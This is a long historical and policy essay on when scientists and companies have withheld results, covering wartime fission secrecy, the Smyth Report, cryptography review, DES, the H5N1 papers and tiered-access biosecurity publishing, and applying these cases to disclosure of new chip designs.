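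In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, Smyth blames Joliot's refusal to join the secrecy agreement on one letter published in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who used Joliot's papers and interviews with the people involved, gives several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared losing funds for it if others published first. The pact had no precedent, and as far as the group knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were promoting it. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy.

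Joliot's group doubted that the others would keep quiet. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which a group overestimates the benefits of publishing. Suppose six laboratories agree not to publish, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement. A laboratory that stays silent then has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the other five publish, and perhaps take the credit. It may reasonably decide to publish even if it would prefer everyone to stay silent.

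The French estimate soon led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments to uranium. Weart thinks its publication set off official research in both countries, and possibly in the Soviet Union.

### American editors agree to wait

British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission after war began in September 1939, but American journals kept printing fission research. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on reactors. He also proposed paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they needed publications to establish themselves. The American government's uranium committee let the scientists decide whether to publish.

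Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a voluntary system for reviewing papers before publication through the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers that might be sensitive, and he circulated them to a small committee, which cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit told editors he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates. The *Physical Review* printed the first report of plutonium in 1946, marked as received in January 1941. According to Smyth, the arrangement was "very successful in preventing publication", though most physicists soon moved into war work and had little to submit.

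A mistake in June 1940 helped Breit's cause. Two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of a new element, neptunium, without seeing its connection to chain reactions. Louis Turner of Princeton had just withheld a paper that explained the connection. An author can't always tell which results are sensitive, particularly when the paper that would reveal the danger has been withheld.

Breit had a much easier task than Szilard. He needed a few editors to cooperate rather than every laboratory in four countries, and he could offer authors some protection for their claims to priority. The war also made a great difference. As the German army was overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

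### Two typed copies in Birmingham

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need far less uranium than others had assumed. They sent their findings to the British government in a two-part memorandum instead of submitting them to a journal. They had only two copies of each part typed, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*.

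Frisch and Peierls thought Germany might be building a bomb because so much fission research was already public. But if nobody there had thought of it, even a rumour could supply the idea, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they wanted Britain to build a bomb, at least as a counter-threat, so their secrecy was not meant to stop the weapon. The memorandum led to the British programme that later merged with the American one. They also warned that radiation would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the bomb.

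Secrecy immediately cut the government off from the two people who understood the idea best. Officials classified both authors as enemy aliens and at first told them nothing about the committee considering their proposal.

### Did an unpublished number mislead Germany?

A reactor of the kind Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

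The German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement and reported in January 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, also blamed Bothe's error for Germany's failure to build a graphite reactor.

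Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, disputes this. By his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities in the graphite and told the army's weapons office. The army decided that pure enough graphite would be too expensive, since it expected to get heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the Germans already had the correction that the American paper would have given them.

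Publishing the number might still have affected the army's decision by showing that pure graphite was worth paying for. But even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb, and its leaders never committed the money or people. The secrecy probably delayed a German reactor, but there is much less reason to think it prevented a German bomb. The secrecy also misled allies, since French physicists who escaped to England had chosen heavy water too, and the British followed them.

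### Flerov looks for the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

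The strength of Flerov's inference depended on how likely the papers were to disappear without a secret project. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret project, and that such a project would give the papers a 90% chance of disappearing. If they would otherwise have only a 5% chance of disappearing, their absence should raise the reader's estimate to 67%. But many American physicists had left their own research to work on radar. If that alone gave the papers a 50% chance of disappearing, the estimate should rise only to 17%. Flerov was right, but he could not have been sure from the journals alone.

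His letter's influence on the start of the Soviet bomb programme is uncertain. Popular accounts often credit it with starting the programme, but Soviet spies had sent Moscow information from the British programme in the autumn of 1941, several months earlier. The Soviet government approved a small project in late 1942, after receiving warnings from both him and the spies.

Outsiders probably learn the most from silence when people who used to publish a lot suddenly stop. A chip company that has always kept its circuits secret reveals little by continuing to do so. But if a company regularly published measurements of one component and then stopped, rivals might look more closely at that component. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has compared quantum computing to the period when nuclear scientists were choosing what to publish.

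Publishing a paper can also reveal information that isn't in its text. John Manley, who reviewed papers for release after the war, explained in a 1950 article that a result could seem to come from ordinary scientific curiosity until readers learned which laboratory had produced it, and that the laboratory's identity might reveal what the government was developing. Reviewers therefore had to consider the author's name and employer as well as the physics.

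### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The report is the closest precedent for publishing a new technology's theory while withholding its engineering. It covered the general physics, the organisation of the project and the main industrial methods, but left out how to build the weapon, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry.

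Smyth and Richard Tolman, scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had agreed on a rule for what could go in. The information had to be important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it from what was known, including the fact that the project had succeeded.
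- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last condition replaces a vague question about danger with a rough estimate of how much time a reader would save. Groves also considered equipment. He wanted to exclude work on materials partly because an ordinary scientist could not get the supplies to repeat it. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble rediscovering that work.

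Supporters of the report had opposite motives. Smyth wanted citizens to understand a weapon that would change world politics. Security officials feared that so many people knew parts of the story that it would leak anyway, and wanted a clear limit on what anyone could say. They believed that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to protect, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's OSTI. In his foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more and warned that unauthorised disclosures could be punished under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in his 2021 book *Restricted Data* that "disclosure could be a form of control as well", as quoted in a review by the Federation of American Scientists.

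The rule also distorted the public's view of the project. Physics was easier to release than chemistry or engineering, so the report gave it more space. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that this helped create the lasting impression that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves. A chip company that publishes only its algorithms could similarly mislead investors about which parts of its work are hardest.

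### How much did it help the Soviet Union?

Soviet officials had the report translated within months and printed about 30,000 copies. They distributed it to scientists and engineers in their own bomb programme, who consulted it when they ran into difficulties. In a later edition, the Americans removed a sentence about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the reactors making plutonium. The deletion drew the translators' attention to the sentence, and they restored it in the Russian edition.

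Some Americans thought the report gave away far too much. In 1947, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it a serious breach of security. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, thought its details were invaluable to any country starting out, because they showed which approaches could succeed. But he still thought publishing it was wise on balance, because complete silence would have encouraged leaks.

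Smyth defended the report's release in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* in 1962. He thought the great disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that an atomic bomb could be made. After that, he argued, any large industrial country with good scientists could eventually build one. He thought it was impossible to estimate how much the report had helped, but that even a year or two's delay would not have mattered much by 1962. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb quickly, although the United States had officially released no information about one. This is a fair point about the limits of secrecy, but it doesn't show that the earlier report was useless to Soviet engineers.

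Espionage makes the report's effect very hard to isolate. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the report was useful for teaching but that other countries had to supply the details themselves. The spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet designers tested that design before any of their own because they feared execution if the first test failed.

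The report was probably of little use to the few Soviet leaders who could read the spies' material. It may have mattered more to the many engineers without that access, because officials could hand them a published American book without revealing an agent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but nobody can say how much later the test would have come without the report.

After the war, Groves asked Tolman to chair a committee on what else to release. In its first report, of November 1945, which Manley quotes, the committee doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country in the long run. It saw good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would leave the country disastrously weak after perhaps twenty. Under its three-class system, reviewers could release basic science at once. They had to hold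 science directly relevant to production or weapons until international conditions allowed its release, and weapon designs and stockpile figures until the threat of atomic war had really fallen. By the end of 1946 reviewers had cleared about 500 documents, which many outside scientists thought was very few.

### Kurchatov opens up fusion

Fusion joins light nuclei, as happens in the Sun, whereas fission splits heavy ones. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a secret programme to generate power from controlled fusion. Fusion also provides energy in a hydrogen bomb, and officials feared that neutrons from a fusion reactor could be used to make bomb material.

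Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, visited Britain with the Soviet leaders in April 1956. He gave a lecture at Harwell, the main British nuclear laboratory, about experiments with powerful electric currents in gas. He said Soviet scientists had detected neutrons, but that these did not prove the gas had become hot enough for true fusion. His hosts had been doing similar work that they could not discuss freely, and they learned from the lecture that they had little lead to protect by keeping it secret.

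Britain and the United States released their controlled fusion research in 1958, in time for the second Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva that September. A reviewer of Wellerstein's book, writing in Inference, had needed a security clearance to attend a fusion seminar shortly before. The reviewer recalls that the Russians turned out to have more to teach the Americans than to learn from them.

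Officials had good reasons to consider the release safe. Nobody was close to a working reactor, so the prospect of one producing bomb material had become remote. All three countries had also run into many of the same difficulties, and sharing research might help them all. However, the United States kept much of its laser fusion work secret until the 1990s because it was closer to weapons research.

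Open publication did not prevent errors at first. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but within months they found that the neutrons had another cause, much as Kurchatov had warned. Openness worked better in 1968, when Soviet scientists reported unusually high temperatures in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Many Western scientists doubted the result, but the following year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed it. Other countries soon built tokamaks, and China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are now jointly building a very large one, ITER, in France.

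This cooperation is encouraging, but fusion was an easy case because the secret governments gave up had little immediate commercial or military value. No company was about to sell a reactor, and no power station runs on fusion even now.

### Uranium, transistors and the state

The nuclear cases support one part of the argument for partial release in computing. No one built a bomb from theory alone, and rivals may have learned more from a successful demonstration than from a published equation. Similarly, a competitor who has Extropic's papers and software still has most of the engineering to do.

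But a bomb also needs material that is scarce and very hard to make. The American project cost almost $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, largely to produce uranium and plutonium for a few weapons. Anyone who read the Smyth Report and wanted to build a bomb still faced that cost. Inspectors can also look for the factories and account for the material.

Silicon is cheap, and many foundries can print ordinary circuits, though fewer can make the most advanced chips, which depend on ASML's machines. Extropic's chips use mature transistor processes, so a competitor with the complete layouts and a willing foundry would have much less left to do than a government with a description of a bomb. The Smyth Report is therefore a poor argument for publishing such layouts. Its 15-person test would also be risky for a start-up, because saving a rival a year could eliminate the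 start-up's lead.

Governments also had far more control over nuclear research than they have over chips. They paid for most of it, owned the factories and were the only customers for the weapons. D'Agostino (2021) explains that "restricted data" became a special legal category for American nuclear information. Under the 1946 law that created the category, such information can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. American export law, by contrast, mostly lets chip developers publish what they like.

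A chip developer that withholds a design for the public's sake would bear most of the cost itself. Breit could offer a university physicist credit for a delayed paper, but a start-up can't use an early date on an unpublished design to pay its engineers or win back customers from a rival. In 1940, Szilard suggested compensating young physicists for not publishing. A government that wanted companies to withhold valuable designs might have to compensate them too, on a much larger scale.

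## What did cryptography and biology learn about withholding results?

The American government paid for most nuclear research and could make it secret by law. It had much less control over the university researchers who began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, or over the virologists who wrote two alarming influenza papers in 2011. Cryptographers now publish almost everything, though they usually wait a short time if a result exposes a flaw in a system people use. Biologists publish most of their work too, but some have looked for ways to show dangerous details only to vetted readers.

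### A warning about arms exports

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone could use to encrypt a message and a private one needed to read it. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA.

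In RSA, the recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product along with a second number. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the product is 33, and the second number is also 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private key is 7, so she calculates 31⁷, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. She used the primes to find 7, which works because the published 3 times 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. An eavesdropper can easily split 33 into its primes and do the same, but real products have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to split those on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

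In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on the subject. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

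Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, though a prosecutor might disagree. Hellman recalled the lawyer telling him informally that the university would defend him, but "we can't go to jail for you" (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Because a long court case would have hurt his two students more than a tenured professor, Hellman presented their work for them at the conference that October, and the government took no action.

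Hellman had earlier tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. Secrecy had caused a similar problem in 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published a sensitive result because nobody had warned them.

The government did order some inventors who applied for patents to keep their work secret. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, faced a fine and up to two years in prison if he disclosed his encryption device. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within months.

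### Forty-six papers and two objections

Inman wanted a law that would restrict cryptography research as the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear research, but he found no support in Congress. The NSA also reviewed cryptographers' applications for government grants, but this was a poor way to spot important work in advance. The agency approved the proposal that paid for Rivest's work on RSA because, according to an internal history, the wording was too general for anyone to notice the threat.

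In 1981 a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply, even after an appeal. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

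Wallerstein reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982, objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But the agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without review. The system could not prevent this, because an author with a historic result had the most to lose from a delay and could decline to submit it.

The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had suited a field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. It also had expert reviewers. Thermodynamic computing may still be small enough for a similar arrangement, but AI hardware as a whole is far too large, and no government agency understands it as well as the NSA understood codes.

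Publication did less harm than Inman had feared, because foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods. By 2014 he was more worried about American companies with weak encryption, and said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good systems available. Hellman regretted basing his decision to publish on ego, even though events had largely proved him right. Researchers with a breakthrough and start-ups looking for investors are both poor judges of whether the world needs to see their results immediately.

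### A cipher with unexplained tables

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the American government adopted it in 1977 for data that was sensitive but not classified. DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. The government published the whole method but did not explain its design, in particular how IBM had chosen the lookup tables that do most of the scrambling. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages encrypted with DES.

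Coppersmith (1994) finally gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He had been on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how encryption changes that difference.

This works because the key cancels out of the difference between two messages. DES mixes in the key by comparing it with the message bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they don't. The messages 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third bit. With the key 0110 they become 1101 and 1111, which also differ only in the third bit. So the attacker knows the difference going into the tables without knowing the key. If the tables turn that difference into a particular new difference unusually often, he can predict how it will change over several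 rounds, and pairs that come out as predicted reveal parts of the key.

The IBM team therefore chose tables in which any given change in the input produces the same change in the output at most a quarter of the time. They also arranged the wiring between rounds so that a difference must pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 tables over 12 rounds. If the tables behave independently, the attacker's prediction is right at most (1/4)¹⁹ of the time, or about once in 275 billion pairs. The best attack of this kind in 1994 required the key holder to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which was infeasible.

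After talking to the NSA, IBM decided to keep all this secret. Explaining the tables would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Academics rediscovered the method between 1988 and 1990. Biham and Shamir developed it most fully, and their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* notes that the IBM team had kept it secret for 18 years.

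Coppersmith wrote partly to clear his own design of suspicion, but the rediscovery supports him. The same attack quickly broke versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, but was of little practical use against DES. But the suspicion had some basis. Declassified documents show that the NSA asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

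The long silence protected the NSA's advantage. It did not harm DES users, whose cipher already had the defence, but it harmed people who relied on weaker ciphers without knowing that anyone could break them. It also made an honest design look suspicious, since outsiders could not tell whether it hid a strength or a weakness.

### Open locks, secret keys

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this principle in 1883. A bank whose key leaks can change it the same day, but if its security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, it has to replace every machine that uses it. Anyone who buys one of those machines can take it apart to learn the design. Public designs also attract experts who look for mistakes, so users have some reason to trust a cipher that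 has survived years of scrutiny.

When DES needed a successor, the American government held an open contest. It published 15 candidate ciphers, invited anyone to attack them, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians, who had explained their design in full. Nobody had to accept unexplained tables on trust, though spies may still know attacks that academics don't.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a weaker argument for publishing chip designs than it may seem. A cryptographic design can be public because a small secret, the key, provides the security. A chip start-up's circuits have no such key. They are valuable because rivals don't have them, and publishing them would give up that value.

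Cryptographers and software engineers delay publication when they find a flaw in a system that people already use. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, and they agree on a publication date that gives the maker time to prepare a repair. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding the flaw themselves, and a repair takes six weeks. Publishing at once would give attackers six weeks to exploit a known flaw, whereas waiting leaves only an 11% chance that they find it before the repair is ready. If the maker takes a year, that chance rises to 65%, so many finders set a deadline, often of 45 or 90 days, and publish whether or not the repair is finished.

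Flaws in chips need to be withheld for longer. In June 2017, researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let one program read another's private data by exploiting how fast processors run instructions before it is clear they are needed. The researchers waited seven months before publishing. Nobody could repair the chips already in people's computers, so the makers changed the software around them, which slowed some machines down. A full fix required new processors.

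### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two groups, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that H5N1 could change so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half the people known to have caught it. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The American government, which had funded both groups, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers.

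That December the board recommended publishing the findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). This partial release would have had the same limitation as any other, because readers would still have learned from the shortened papers that such a virus was possible.

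Some people had a good reason to see the details, such as health officials who wanted to check whether wild viruses were changing in the same way. Many of them worked in countries where H5N1 was spreading among poultry. To share the missing pages only with such people, somebody would have had to decide who qualified, send them the pages, and make sure the pages went no further. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that influenza experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 thought it too difficult to set up such a system quickly under so many national and international laws, and agreed that redaction was "not viable". Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, said that American officials had also tried hard to set one up and had run into "all kinds of difficulties".

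In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's, on which the board wanted further clarification. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) explains that the board had new epidemiological data, security information and advice from influenza experts. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand how the work could help public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his results showed how few changes the viruses then in circulation would need.

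Both papers appeared in full, one in May and the other in June. Fouchier first had to get a Dutch government export licence, which he applied for under protest, to send his revised manuscript to an American journal. American export law exempts such manuscripts, but other countries may interpret their own rules differently.

The reversal doesn't show the board was wrong in December, since it was then judging different manuscripts with less information. It had also asked for something nobody could provide. No attack is known to have drawn on the papers, but biological attacks are so rare that this proves little.

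### Who may read the rest?

In 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) under the kind of arrangement that had been missing in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for genes from dangerous organisms. The paper reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that thousands of the resulting orders passed these checks. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

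The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw. They began in late 2023, told the makers of the screening programs, and spent ten months working confidentially with them on a repair. *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, says the researchers delayed publication until the improved programs were in wide use. The repair still misses a small fraction of the redesigned proteins.

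They also had to decide whom to tell along the way. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, their working rule was that they could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. The Smyth Report used a similar test in 1945, but it allowed publication of anything a college laboratory could discover within a year. The 2023 rule was much stricter, and it governed private conversations rather than publication.

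The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The researchers then proposed tiered access, giving sensitive material only to vetted people, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts. Anyone can read the paper. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the rest in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

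A researcher who wants more has to tell IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

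It is hard to tell how well the scheme works. Accounts from the weeks after publication explain how to apply but give no figures for requests, approvals or refusals. They also don't mention anyone repeating the study with the restricted material, which would be the best evidence that scientists can still check results under tiered access.

Outside scientists mostly welcomed the project. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that he reacted favourably but asked what other vulnerabilities remained unknown, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Attempts to order dangerous DNA seem rare, which is somewhat reassuring. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker that took part in the project, had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years.

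The more specific criticisms came from people who know the process well. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (National Academies, 2025) describes a workshop where James Diggans of Twist Bioscience discussed the review of an earlier report on the project. The reviewers disagreed widely about what was dangerous, and the most cautious had the most influence because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Each reviewer therefore had something close to a veto, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

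Other speakers raised cost and fairness. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, said that academics and small start-ups could not afford to run such schemes and that governments would have to help. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, wanted scientists with fewer resources to have a say in the rules. A committee that relies on employers to vouch for applicants may well favour those from famous universities.

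Yassif argues that access to the data used to train biological AI models should also be tiered, but says nobody has settled how much of it to restrict. In June 2026, Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* reported that the field was still exploring such schemes. It found that some experts favoured strict controls, while many scientists were convinced that the new tools help defenders more than attackers.

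### Which precedent fits a new chip?

The screening flaw was in software, so a few companies could repair it before the researchers published. A virus can't be repaired, and a vaccine may take months to develop and longer to reach everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of HIV to point out that there may never be one. Delaying publication is therefore most useful when somebody can use the time to fix the problem. If nobody can, the options are to publish, restrict access for a long time, or not do the research.

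The cryptographers' practice of publishing suits the theory of a new computer, because the theory usually exposes no flaw in existing systems and many groups could work it out. The exception is a theoretical result that brings an attack on a working system closer, such as a way for a quantum computer to break encryption with fewer resources. The people who maintain the system then need a warning and time to replace it. Google invoked coordinated disclosure for its quantum result in 2026.

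A chip's architecture and interface benefit from outside scrutiny much as a cipher does. For example, customers who share a machine will want to know how it keeps their data apart, and an outsider may spot a leak that the designers missed. The developer should expect to hear about such leaks privately and have a plan for them before it ships anything, since even an imperfect response to Spectre and Meltdown took seven months.

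Simulators and programming tools rarely need restrictions, because they don't do anything harmful by themselves. A finished program might do harm if its main use is to attack something. The developer can publish the compiler but withhold that program, and let vetted researchers inspect it.

Design files are the hardest case because, as with the influenza papers, no patch can fix the risk that publication creates. But anyone who wants the chip still needs a foundry to turn the layout into a physical object. Foundries could check orders much as DNA synthesis companies do, though the safeguard would be weak if some foundries didn't.

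Tiered access could be useful for layouts even when the developer's motive is commercial. Extropic, for example, could let a few independent engineers examine Z1's circuits under a confidentiality agreement and report whether its energy estimates are realistic. A trusted body would need to choose the engineers, or outsiders would suspect Extropic of picking friendly ones. Showing unpublished circuits to a foreign engineer may also require an export licence, which is the kind of legal trouble that worried the influenza experts in 2012.

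Foundries already use something like tiered access for manufacturing know-how, giving design kits to customers and recipes only to their own staff. They pay for this themselves because it protects their business. A scheme that protects the public needs someone else to pay, as Microsoft's researchers found when they had to endow their own scheme.

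## Can a developer prove a result and withhold the method?

On 31 March 2026, Google announced that a quantum computer could break a widely used kind of encryption with far less hardware than researchers had thought. It published estimates of the computing resources the attack would need but withheld the circuits, which list the operations the computer would perform. To show that the circuits existed, it released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Two months later, a French researcher published circuits that were about as good.

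*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates the requirement at fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about 20 times fewer than the previous estimate. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer has to combine hundreds of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

### What the attack has to compute

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number k, and her software adds a public starting point to itself k times to get her public key. An ordinary computer can calculate the key almost instantly, but nobody knows how to work back from it to k in a reasonable time. Anyone who did could sign payments in her name. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve called secp256k1, for which k is up to 256 bits long.

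Shor's algorithm finds k on a quantum computer, and most of its computation is adding points. It works with two 256-bit numbers, so a simple version needs 512 additions, one for each bit. Google's version looks up a precomputed point for every 16 bits, which cuts the number of additions to 32, and other shortcuts reduce it to 28.

The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, an expensive operation on three qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, give this formula for the whole algorithm:

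Total Toffoli gates = 28 × (A + 3 × 2¹⁶)

A is the number of Toffoli gates in one point addition, and 3 × 2¹⁶, or 196,608, is the number needed to look up the ready-made point three times. The faster of Google's two circuits uses at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates per addition, or about 64 million in total, which Google rounds up to 70 million. A superconducting quantum computer of the kind Google has in mind would take about 18 minutes to run the circuit. It could do half the work before the victim's public key is revealed, then finish in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

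Babbush and colleagues thought detailed circuits could help attackers. But if they had also withheld their estimate of the computing resources an attack would need, people might have believed they had more time to change their encryption than they did. Publishing the estimate without evidence could also have caused needless panic among cryptocurrency owners.

### How the proof worked

The security firm Trail of Bits explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and announces the answer, 5. A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the secret is a circuit and the program is a tester, which does the following:

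1. It publishes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random test cases. Google can't pick easy ones, because any change to the circuit also changes the tests.
3. It simulates the circuit on each case and checks that the points add up correctly. An ordinary computer can do this for a single addition, though not for Shor's algorithm as a whole.
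4. It counts the qubits and Toffoli gates and stops if either number exceeds the stated limit.

Other software then converts the record of this run into a short proof that anyone can check. For one point addition, the limits were 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates in one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates in the other.

A circuit that got more than 1% of additions wrong would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing all the tests, which is less than one in 10³⁹. The chance has to be tiny because a cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit until one version passed. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong, so Google didn't need to prove that the circuit was always right.

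### What readers still had to trust

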